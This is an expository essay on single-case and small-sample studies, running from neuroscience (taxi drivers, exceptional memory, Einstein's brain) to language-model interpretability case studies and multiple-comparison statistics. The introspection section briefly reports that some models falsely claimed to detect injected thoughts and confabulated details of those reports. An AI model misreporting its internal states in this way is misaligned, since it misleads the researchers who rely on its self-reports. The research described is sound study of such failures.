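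Both kinds of training improved the skills they targeted. The navigators' average error in a new part of the city fell from 79 to 47 on the study's scale, and within five days a typical person in the word group went from recalling 25–30 words to recalling 60–65. But the hippocampus did not measurably change in any group. The data were about 18 times more likely if the type of training made no difference to hippocampal growth than if it did.

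This is good evidence that people can improve a lot at navigation or memory without their hippocampi growing by an amount that MRI can detect. It isn't a failed replication of the taxi study, because 20 hours of training is far less than 5,800. Zheng and colleagues did find changes in how similarly pairs of regions represented information during a memory task. They tested all 29,161 pairs of 242 regions and corrected for the number of comparisons. None of the changes that survived correction involved the hippocampus.

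Hippocampal size probably also doesn't explain why some ordinary people navigate better than others. In *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?*, Clark, Monk and colleagues (2020) scanned 217 people and tested their navigation, their memory for their own lives, and their ability to imagine scenes and future events. They excluded taxi drivers, pilots and memory competitors. They found little evidence that hippocampal volume was related to any of these skills, even after examining 21 further measures from the tests. The one positive link with navigation involved 17 voxels (the small units of volume in a scan) at the edge of a cluster that lay mostly outside the hippocampus.

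A similar question is whether Einstein's parietal lobes contributed to his scientific creativity. *Different brain structures associated with artistic and scientific creativity* found no significant link between parietal grey matter and scientific creativity in 356 young adults.

### People who remember almost every day

People with highly superior autobiographical memory can recall something from nearly every day of their lives, usually from late childhood on. Given a date, they can often name the day of the week and describe what they did. The first modern report, from 2006, described a woman under the pseudonym AJ, and researchers have since identified almost a hundred others.

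*Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024) reviews 20 studies of this ability, eight of which are single-case studies. The table gives the main structural results. The amygdala and perirhinal cortex both lie close to the hippocampus.

| People studied | Controls | Structural differences from controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HK, a blind man aged 20 | 30 | Larger right amygdala; smaller hippocampus on both sides |
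| MM, a man aged 63 | 5 | Larger temporal poles; smaller right perirhinal cortex |
| BB, a man aged 20 | 10 | More grey matter in several areas on the left, reaching the back of the hippocampus |
| BB, in another study | 16 | None significant |
| Group of 11 | 19 | Differences in several regions and fibre tracts, but not in hippocampal volume |
| Group of 8 | 21 | None significant |

BB, who has an exceptional memory, had a large posterior hippocampus in one study, but the result was not replicated in a second study that compared him with a larger control group. HK has the same ability and an unusually small hippocampus, while RS and GC had no significant structural differences. A researcher who had studied only BB could have concluded that a large posterior hippocampus produces an exceptional memory, as it seemed to in taxi drivers.

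Three of the group papers use the same eight people, so the group studies provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Talbot and colleagues still conclude that the structural results point to several deep regions and parts of the temporal lobe. That conclusion seems too strong, because the positive results mostly involve different regions and several studies found nothing.

It is also hard to find controls who differ from this group only in memory. In one study of 30 people with the ability, the average score for obsessive-compulsive symptoms was 31.75, close to the 33.3 typical of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Any difference between their brains and those of controls might therefore be related to the obsessive traits rather than to memory.

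LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, asked people about events from a week, a month, a year and ten years earlier. People with this kind of memory recalled no more events than controls after a week, but far more at the longer delays. The consistency of their recall was related to their obsessive-compulsive tendencies. They may keep going over their memories, which would be a form of practice even if they don't think of it that way.

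Researchers have also considered whether these people are simply bad at forgetting. In *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory* (2025), 12 people with the ability and 30 controls saw words, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. Both groups forgot to a similar extent. The people with superior memory had more activity in several brain regions, and the paper suggests that they need extra resources to forget because they process the words more strongly at first. This explanation is post hoc, and less activity could have been explained just as plausibly as a sign of efficient forgetting.

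### Memory champions and musicians

Competitors in the World Memory Championships are a useful comparison because they can explain their methods. Many use the method of loci, in which they imagine placing each item along a familiar route and then retrace the route to recall the list. *Neural Evidence of Superior Memory* reports that, while memorising, such competitors had more activity than controls in the right posterior hippocampus and other areas involved in spatial memory. It attributes the difference to their strategy. Clark and colleagues report that the hippocampi of memory champions were no larger than those of controls.

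A simple way to check whether this strategy produces the ability is to teach it to other people. Zheng's word group learned a version of the method that uses points in time instead of places, and roughly doubled the number of words they could recall. They were still far below championship standard, and repeating the same list must have helped them too. But the experiment makes it less likely that champions depend on an unusual brain structure.

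Absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for reference, is harder to teach to adults than to children. Fewer than 1% of people have it, compared with up to 23% of professional musicians, according to *A Tendency Towards Details?* (2019). The best-supported finding is that musicians with absolute pitch have a stronger leftward asymmetry in the planum temporale, an area of cortex involved in hearing. *Moderating variables of music training-induced neuroplasticity* (2013) lists four studies that found this.

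*A Tendency Towards Details?* reports that the asymmetry of the planum temporale seems to come from a smaller area on the right. The asymmetry therefore may not show that a large left planum temporale helps people to name notes. Several research groups can agree that the two sides differ in size without knowing which side is unusual.

Other findings are less consistent. The 2013 review reports a larger right auditory area in people with absolute pitch, while *The neuroscience of music perception* (2025) describes more grey matter in auditory areas on the left. According to the 2025 review, most of this evidence comes from single scans of selected groups of musicians. People with absolute pitch usually started music early, so these studies can't separate an inherited difference from the effects of childhood training.

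Comparing people with different amounts of training can help a little. *TASH* (2020), which introduces software for measuring an auditory region called Heschl's gyrus, found an average thickness of 2.40 mm in professional musicians, 2.41 mm in amateurs and 2.32 mm in non-musicians. If thickness simply increased with practice, the professionals should have had a thicker gyrus than the amateurs. The effect may level off after some training, or people with a thicker gyrus may be more likely to take up an instrument.

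### Why small samples exaggerate

Most of these groups have no more than a few dozen members. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, tested how reliably such samples reveal links between brain measures and ordinary differences in ability or mental health. They used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total, the largest with 35,735.

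The links were measured as correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. In the main analysis of 3,928 children, ignoring sign, the median correlation was 0.01, and only the top 1% were stronger than 0.06. The strongest correlation that replicated in other children was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people.

Suppose that the true correlation between the thickness of a brain region and a test score is 0.06, and that a hundred laboratories each scan 25 people, which is about the median for brain imaging studies. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at *p* < 0.05, so a laboratory that measured the true value would not get a significant result. About six of the hundred would get one, and all six would overestimate the size of the correlation at least sixfold. On average, one of the six would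 also get its direction wrong. If only these six publish, the link will look strong in the literature when it is actually very weak.

Larger samples reduce the problem slowly, because the random error in a correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of people. Marek and colleagues found that even with 1,000 people, at least half of the significant correlations were at least twice their true size. They also checked how often a correlation was significant and in the same direction in two separate samples of equal size. This happened about 5% of the time with samples under 500 and 25% of the time with samples of almost 2,000. Some of the correlations that failed this test were real, but one of the samples missed them.

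Correcting for multiple comparisons, the usual remedy for uncorrected searching, removes false findings. But in a small sample, only very large correlations can pass the stricter threshold, and those are the most likely to be exaggerated. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, researchers need about 2,200 people without the correction and 9,500 with it.

Zheng and colleagues report that, in the word group, people with larger hippocampi improved more at learning new lists, with a correlation of 0.61 in 26 people. The correlation remained significant after correction, but the researchers call it exploratory, and hippocampal volume had no such relationship with learning in the navigation group. The true correlation is probably much weaker.

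*Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) describes similar difficulty replicating an earlier link between personality and brain connectivity. It recommends caution about statistical tests across the whole brain but does not rule out the link.

### When a few people are enough

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that the call for thousands of people is too broad, because models that combine signals from many regions can replicate with far fewer. Marek and colleagues had also found that such models do better than single measures. For one kind of intelligence, the best model's predictions correlated at 0.39 with the scores of new people, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection. But the average correlation for these models dropped from 0.46 in the data used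 to build them to 0.17 in new data, so they need to be tested on new people. A model that uses the whole brain is also less useful for tracing an ability to one part.

Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, emphasize study design rather than sample size alone. Marek and colleagues agree that their own estimate doesn't apply to every kind of study. They say small samples can be enough when researchers follow the same people over time, or study large effects such as those of brain lesions.

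Following the same people over time helps because each person serves as their own control. For example, hippocampal volume might vary between people with a standard deviation of 10%, while repeat scans of one person vary by only 1%, and training might enlarge the hippocampus by 2%. Comparing 20 trained people with 20 untrained ones would give a random error of about 3.2% in the difference, too large to detect the growth reliably. Scanning the same 20 people before and after training would reduce the error to about 0.3%, so the growth would be easy to detect.

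So Marek's results give us more reason to distrust small studies that correlate brain measures with ability across ordinary people. They don't justify dismissing the before-and-after taxi study, which looked for growth within each man. Comparisons between a rare group and controls fall between these two cases. People at the extreme of an ability may differ from others by more than ordinary people differ among themselves, so a small group could be enough, but researchers can't assume such a large difference just because the ability is impressive.

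### Selection, practice and different routes to the same ability

Studying more people doesn't remove bias in how they came to be in the group. A study of a thousand taxi drivers would estimate very precisely how their brains differ from other people's, but all of them would still have chosen the job and passed the exams. A larger study of superior autobiographical memory might confirm a brain difference that is actually related to obsessive-compulsive traits rather than memory. Random assignment solves this problem for a few weeks of training, but researchers can't randomly assign children to a musical upbringing or adults to four years of learning London's streets.

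A group average can also hide different mechanisms behind the same ability. If half the group had a small hippocampus, like HK, and the other half had one that was partly large, like BB in one study, the average might look normal. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that the hippocampus has nothing to do with the ability. Studying each person in detail would reveal the split, but researchers would need repeat scans and good controls for each person to tell a real difference from noise.

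Even clear growth during training doesn't show that the skill requires the extra tissue. The successful trainees' hippocampi may have grown because storing a map of London requires more tissue, or the growth may be a side effect of so much studying. Following drivers into retirement could help settle this, because Woollett and Maguire mention earlier work suggesting that the hippocampus returns to normal after drivers stop working. If retired drivers could still plan routes across London after the extra volume had gone, it would be hard to argue that the skill depends on it.

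## Case studies of single neurons, features and circuits

Most well-known claims about what a neuron or circuit does come from close study of a single model. In that respect, this research is more like the studies of Einstein's brain, which examined one person, than the studies of taxi drivers, which examined groups.

### What researchers choose

A researcher writing such a case study has to choose an ability, a model, some prompts and a part of the network, and then which examples to print. Each choice can make the result look cleaner or more general than it is.

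Researchers naturally choose to study abilities they have some hope of explaining. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, say they chose their task partly because a simple procedure can solve it. That was sensible for an early attempt, but success on such a task gives little reason to expect success with abilities that no simple procedure can produce. Prompts also often come from a few templates, which leave out most ways of wording the same request.

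The choice of examples matters most when researchers name a neuron. They commonly run the network on a large collection of texts, sort the texts by the neuron's output and read the top ten. If a neuron responds most strongly to a small number of dates and slightly less strongly to thousands of football scores, the top ten will contain only dates.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network on about 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network reads a text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and keeps a running summary of it in 4,096 units. They trained it only to predict the next byte, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

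The team then trained a simple classifier to sort reviews into positive and negative, using the units' values at the end of each text. The classifier relied on one unit much more than the others. On film reviews from IMDB, this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that this unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

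That doesn't follow, because the other 4,095 units could contain the same information as this one, which would explain why they add little once the classifier has it. Testing this requires removing the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) did so on four sets of reviews in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, training a new classifier each time. The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

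| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 points on three of the sets and raised it slightly on the other. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random groups of 100 units, and most did better than the sentiment unit alone. Comparing 100 units with one is uneven, but the result shows that the network holds plenty of information about sentiment outside the sentiment unit.

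Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's inputs, not from the running network, so their test doesn't contradict Radford's other finding, that the unit affects what the network writes. When Radford's team held the unit at its positive extreme, the network produced favourable reviews ("Best hammock ever!"). At the negative extreme, it produced complaints with some favourable sentences mixed in. The team printed random samples rather than the best ones, but gave no success rate and did not report what happens when another unit is held at an extreme.

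Donnelly and Roegiest trained the network again and found another single unit that strongly predicted sentiment, so the original unit was not a fluke of one training run. The new unit's sign was reversed, as in Nvidia's earlier reproduction.

It is less clear how far the finding extends to other kinds of text. Radford's team trained the network on Amazon reviews because these were similar to the test material, and keeping track of a reviewer's opinion probably helps a network predict the rest of a review. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a summary for general readers, reports weaker results on long documents and on text unlike reviews.

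The values at the end of a text also depend heavily on its last words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the Stanford set, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, little better than guessing. Adding one word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten reduced accuracy to about 50%.

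More recently, *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) looked for sentiment in three transformer language models and removed a direction running from unpleasant to pleasant from their activations. The accuracy of a sentiment classifier fell by 5 to 37 percentage points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. The classifier had learned from the intact activations and was not retrained, so the drop shows that it relied on that direction, but other directions might still contain the same information. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict Donnelly and Roegiest's. The paper does not claim that the direction is the only cause.

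*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) found that directions for emotions overlap substantially with directions for plain positive and negative sentiment. Removing a direction labelled "emotion" can therefore affect a model's judgements of sentiment even if the model has no mechanism specific to emotion.

### A neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to name neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from the sentences that activated them most strongly. The names depended on which text the team used. BERT's final layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and the team treated each number as the output of one neuron.

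Researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They then picked neurons at random and, for each one, found the ten sentences in a collection that produced its highest outputs.

For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", so anyone who looked only at Quora would have called it a song neuron. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. In the novels, characters were taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

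To find out how often this happens, the team used two controls. They collected top sentences for random directions, each of which mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, and drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets judged | Both judges found a pattern | Judges disagreed |
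| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest output of one neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions did just as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is almost no evidence that a neuron is special. If the team had compared neurons only with random sentences, the result of 80% against 14% would have looked like strong evidence that single neurons stand for concepts. The judges found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

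Bolukbasi and colleagues traced much of the illusion to how BERT represents sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to be similar, even if the direction doesn't represent what they share. Different collections of text also lay in largely separate regions, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its 768 numbers. The furthest sentences in one collection therefore had little in common with those in another.

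The judges also contributed, as one found 1.6 patterns per set and another only 0.56. Unusual sentences also recurred, such as a Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the team left out the most unusual sentences.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The team divided the sentences into five bands by a neuron's output and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. In all four collections, 1.9% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. If the bands were in random order and the collections independent, fewer than one pair in ten million would do so. The words that showed the trend most often were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are", so these neurons may track something as simple as grammar or style.

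*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) responded to the problem by studying neurons that predict one particular next word and using top examples from at least two kinds of text. This makes a false pattern less likely, though two kinds would not have revealed all three meanings of neuron 221.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

Wang's team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, performs a sentence-completion task called indirect object identification. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a shop together, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The answer should be Mary. A person could do the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice and giving the one that is left.

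How well GPT-2 small does this task depends on the measure. It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. But the right name's probability averaged only 49%, because the model also assigned probability to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy on the same task. Wang and colleagues mostly used the difference between the two names' scores, which averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

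They worked backwards from the answer. They took each attention head's output from a similar sentence with three unrelated names, fed it into the original run, and measured how far the right name's lead fell. Only a few heads had a large direct effect. Three of these seemed to copy a name from earlier in the sentence, so the team tested whether they copy names in general. The three heads did so more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team then looked for the heads that influence those three, and kept working back in the same way towards the start of the sentence.

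They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Reported role |
| --- | --- |
| Duplicate token heads | Pass on the position of a name that has appeared before |
| Previous token heads and induction heads | Detect the repeated name by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name (S is for subject) |
| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name to the output |
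| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

The team discovered the backup heads unexpectedly, when they knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A researcher who had started with that experiment might have concluded that the name movers do nothing.

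To measure faithfulness, the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. With only the circuit's heads intact, the model's lead was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. The test kept every block of neurons between the attention layers, and the model could not do the task when the team removed all but the first. The 26 heads therefore depend on neurons that the study does not explain. These heads are 18% of the model's 144, but the paper gives the circuit's size as 1.1% because it counts a head separately at each position in the sentence.

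A stricter test is completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect on both. It did when the team removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the set of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most, the two leads differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original lead, so the model must have other ways of finding the name.

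They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its lead differed from the full model's by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they preferred, so judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the circuit they knew was missing parts.

The best evidence for the explanation is a prediction that could have failed. If the model finds the answer by choosing the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause more errors. The team added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The team admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

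The circuit has since become a standard example, and later teams have retested it with other methods. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5's description of it, which names the main kinds of head but wrongly credits Anthropic with the work. An AI agent that seems to rediscover this circuit may be remembering it, so the circuit is a poor test of whether the agent can find new ones.

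### Attribution graphs

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a different method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was selling to the public at the time. They trained 30 million features to substitute for the model's neurons, with most features inactive on any given text. They then drew a separate attribution graph for each prompt, showing the active features and how strongly each one influenced the others and the answer. They pruned each graph, grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups.

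The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it on the real one. When they suppressed the Texas features and turned on features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to work out the answer through Texas and use a shortcut at the same time.

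The team also studied how the model writes rhymes. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, although the team had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it got to the last word. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit".

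Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their published examples are all successes, and estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is rough and subjective, and an explanation that satisfied them could still be wrong. The explained prompts may also be unusual, because a mechanism with a few clear steps is easier to see than one spread over thousands of weak influences.

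"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. In the other half, Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have been planning, or the replacement model used to study it may have lacked features for the words Haiku planned. The study provides good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme in advance, but it doesn't establish how often Haiku does so.

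The team fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effect of each intervention, which made it harder to fit their explanation to the results. However, their procedure sometimes guarantees that changing one feature will affect another as the graph predicts, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

### Models that report an injected concept

Some case studies concern abilities that a model shows only occasionally. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report on their own internal states. This is hard to tell from conversation alone, because a model can describe an internal state convincingly without having access to it.

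Lindsey therefore put a known state into the model by adding the pattern of activations for a concept, such as "volcano", to the model's own activations, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The model has to report the injection before it names the concept. Otherwise the injection might make it write about volcanoes, and it could infer the answer from its own text.

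Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time, according to *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025). That can still be good evidence if the model almost never reports an injection when there isn't one, and Opus 4.1 gave no false alarms in the control trials. Its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If there were 100 control trials, for example, it could be as high as about 3%.

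The result depends on the settings and the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed* reports that models often missed weak injections and became fixated on the concept when the injection was strong. Some versions trained only to be helpful often claimed to detect thoughts that nobody had injected. Researchers could verify only the most basic parts of a model's report, and the other details were probably made up.

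Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection result in large open-weight models. These models often detected that something was wrong but could not identify it, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Detecting an injection seems easier than identifying the injected concept, so a single transcript in which a model correctly names a volcano makes the ability look more precise than it usually is.

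Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates with no false positives. Detection was strongest when models were acting as the assistant they had been trained to be, which suggests that the ability comes largely from later stages of training. *Training Introspective Behavior* shows that researchers can deliberately train part of the ability. After training, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters correctly reported concepts absent from its training examples. This makes the ability easier to study by comparing the same model before and after training, as Woollett and Maguire did with taxi drivers.

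### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-level scheme. An association claim is about which things occur together, such as "this unit's value predicts whether a review is positive". An intervention claim is about the average effect of changing something, such as "holding this unit at its positive extreme produces more favourable reviews". A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case, such as "this review would have been negative if the unit had been lower and everything else had stayed the same". Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level.

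They used the scheme to check 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the level of each claim's method with the level of its wording. Probing counted as association, and ablation and patching counted as intervention. Wording such as "predicts" counted as association, and "mediates" as intervention. "Encodes", "computes" and "*the* circuit" counted as counterfactual because they can imply that a part is necessary or that no other part does the same job.

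By this measure, 99 of the 185 scorable claims, or 53.5%, went beyond the evidence, 23 of them by two levels. Papers on circuits had the highest rate, at 64% on average. Claims in abstracts were no worse than claims elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the problem.

The figure is less reliable than it looks because it is based on judgements by language models. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set with some human oversight, and seven models, including Opus 4.5, repeated them. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.66 on the level of the method but only 0.56 on the level of the claim, below the team's preset standard of 0.6. All seven models agreed on the level of the claim's wording in only about a third of cases. When Opus 4.5 repeated the judgements with a fixed prompt, its figure fell from 53.5% to 41.9%.

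The rate of excessive claims depends heavily on how one reads a few verbs. Many researchers write that a layer "encodes" something when they mean only that a probe can decode it. The coding scheme treats "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist for authors in the same paper lists "X encodes Y" as an association. Joshi and colleagues found that the rate falls to 47% if they excuse claims that count as excessive only because of conventional phrases, and they estimate the true rate at 47–54%. Their repeat with Opus 4.5 gave a rate outside that range.

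They also warn against using the figure as evidence that the findings are unreliable, because a paper can describe a sound experiment in words that are too strong. The survey does support the weaker conclusion that readers often can't tell from a claim's wording what kind of evidence is behind it.

### In defence of case studies

One good case can prove that something is possible. Lindsey and colleagues call their examples "existence proofs", and the rhyming study is one because a single clear example of planning refutes the idea that language models only ever choose one word at a time. Wang's backup heads also prove that a real language model can have components that take over when researchers remove others.

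Case studies also produce hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues argue that as models become more complex, thinking of the right explanation will often be harder than testing it. With an attribution graph, a trained researcher can often get a clear picture of a mechanism in an hour or two, then check it on many more prompts with simpler tools such as probes. They say that many of their findings surprised them, though they did not write down their expectations in advance. Witelson's team also defended their paper on Einstein's brain as a source of hypotheses. Nobody could test those hypotheses on Einstein, while Anthropic's researchers could test an idea about Claude the same afternoon, but in both cases the defence works only if someone does the testing.

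Studying one case closely can also reveal what an average would hide. The model that answered "Austin" used both a two-step route and a shortcut on the same prompt. Average accuracy alone, even on a thousand such questions, would not have separated the two or predicted which questions the model would get wrong if one failed.

Wang and colleagues compare their work to research on model organisms, species such as fruit flies that biologists study to learn about life in general. Fruit flies are useful because biologists have checked which findings also apply to other animals. Wang's team began a similar check on GPT-2 medium, the next larger model. A few heads again directly affected the answer, but some of them did not attend to the two names, and the team suspects that the larger model does something more complicated.

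## The statistics of one case and many measurements

Simple arithmetic shows how many measurements should look unusual in an ordinary brain or network, and how far a case must stand out before chance becomes a poor explanation.

### How many false positives to expect

A *p* value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below a threshold, α, which is often 0.05. If the case is in fact ordinary, a single test gives a false positive with probability α and avoids one with probability 1 − α. The chance of avoiding one in all of *m* independent tests is (1 − α)ᵐ, so the chance of at least one false positive is

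1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

and the average number is *m*α.

Hines counted 28 comparisons in Diamond's study of Einstein's cells. With α = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%, and the expected number is 1.4.

These figures assume independent tests, but Diamond's seven measures overlap. The expected number of false positives is still 1.4, because averages add up however the measures are related. However, related measures tend to give false positives together, so the chance of getting none is higher. If the seven measures in each part of the brain always agreed, there would in effect be only four tests, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. The true figure is probably between 19% and 76%.

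The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. It works for related measures too, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Diamond's *t* of 2.62 (*p* = 0.028) is below the 3.11 required when correcting for just the four published tests. Correcting for all 28 would require a *t* of about 4.4, though that threshold is too strict for measures that overlap this much.

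### Comparing one case with a few controls

Researchers often report how many standard deviations (SDs) a case lies from the control average and look that number up on a bell curve. This is a *z*-score, and it overstates how rare the case is, because it treats the controls' average and SD as exact values for the whole population. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of one person who experiences tastes on hearing words and sounds, instead uses a test by Crawford and Howell that treats the case as a sample of one:

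*t* = (*x* − mean) / (*s*√((*n* + 1)/*n*))

Here *x* is the case's score, and the mean and *s* (the SD) come from *n* controls. The square root accounts for random error in the controls' mean, which adds *s*²/*n* to the estimated variance of the difference. Because the SD is also an estimate, the test compares *t* with a *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution.

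The table shows how often an ordinary case would lie more than two SDs from the control average.

| Number of controls | Chance of lying more than 2 SDs away |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 8.9% |
| 35 | 5.7% |
| 50 | 5.3% |
| According to a *z*-score | 4.6% |

Einstein's hemispheres were exactly two SDs wider than the average of Witelson's 35 male controls. This gives *t* = 1.97 and *p* = 0.057, just short of significance even without correcting for multiple comparisons. Across the team's 45 comparisons, an ordinary brain would reach their two-SD threshold between two and three times on average.

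The difference is larger for Diamond's study. With ten controls, Crawford and Howell's test gives a *t* with 9 degrees of freedom. If Diamond's team used that test, Einstein's ratio was about 2.75 SDs from the average. A *z*-score of 2.75 has a *p* value of 0.006, which would have passed the correction for four tests.

A much worse mistake is to use the ordinary one-sample *t*-test, which treats the case's score as a fixed standard and tests whether the controls' average differs from it. This test divides the difference by *s*/√*n*, so *t* grows as researchers add controls, even if the case is no more unusual. For the width of Einstein's hemispheres, it would give a *t* of 11.8 instead of 1.97. *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data*, a paper on detecting chemical changes in individual patients' DNA, warns that this test gives many false positives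 and recommends Crawford and Howell's instead.

Crawford and Howell's test still assumes that the controls' scores follow a bell curve. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, which tested patients with a rare brain disease, found that this assumption failed on some tasks. Healthy people score near the maximum on easy tasks, which skews the distribution. With 20 or fewer controls, this skew can greatly increase the risk of a false positive.

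Ranking the scores avoids the assumption. If the case is ordinary, each of the *n* + 1 people is equally likely to have the highest score, so the case has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of scoring highest and the same chance of scoring lowest. With Diamond's 11 controls, each chance is 1/12, or 8.3%. Even if Einstein's ratio was lower than every control's, rank alone could not have made it significant at 0.05.

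Falk's team compared Einstein's cortex with 85 control brains. On any one measure, an ordinary brain has a 1/86 chance of falling above all 85 controls and the same chance of falling below them, which gives it a 2.3% chance of falling outside their range. Across 100 measures, an ordinary brain would have about two such "unprecedented" traits on average, and if the measures are independent, it would have a 90% chance of at least one. Even with only 28 measures and a one-sided test, the team would need 559 controls for the most extreme rank to pass a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level.

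### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known demonstration of the multiple comparisons problem. The researchers scanned a dead salmon with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks a signal related to blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. During the scan, they showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling.

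The team compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, one voxel at a time, with a threshold of *p* < 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average. Sixteen is not very surprising, because the team had smoothed the data, as researchers usually do, which makes false positives occur in neighbouring voxels together. They also didn't correct for the similarity between successive scans, which can make noise look more significant than it is. When they corrected for multiple comparisons, no voxels were significant, even when they allowed an error rate of 25%.

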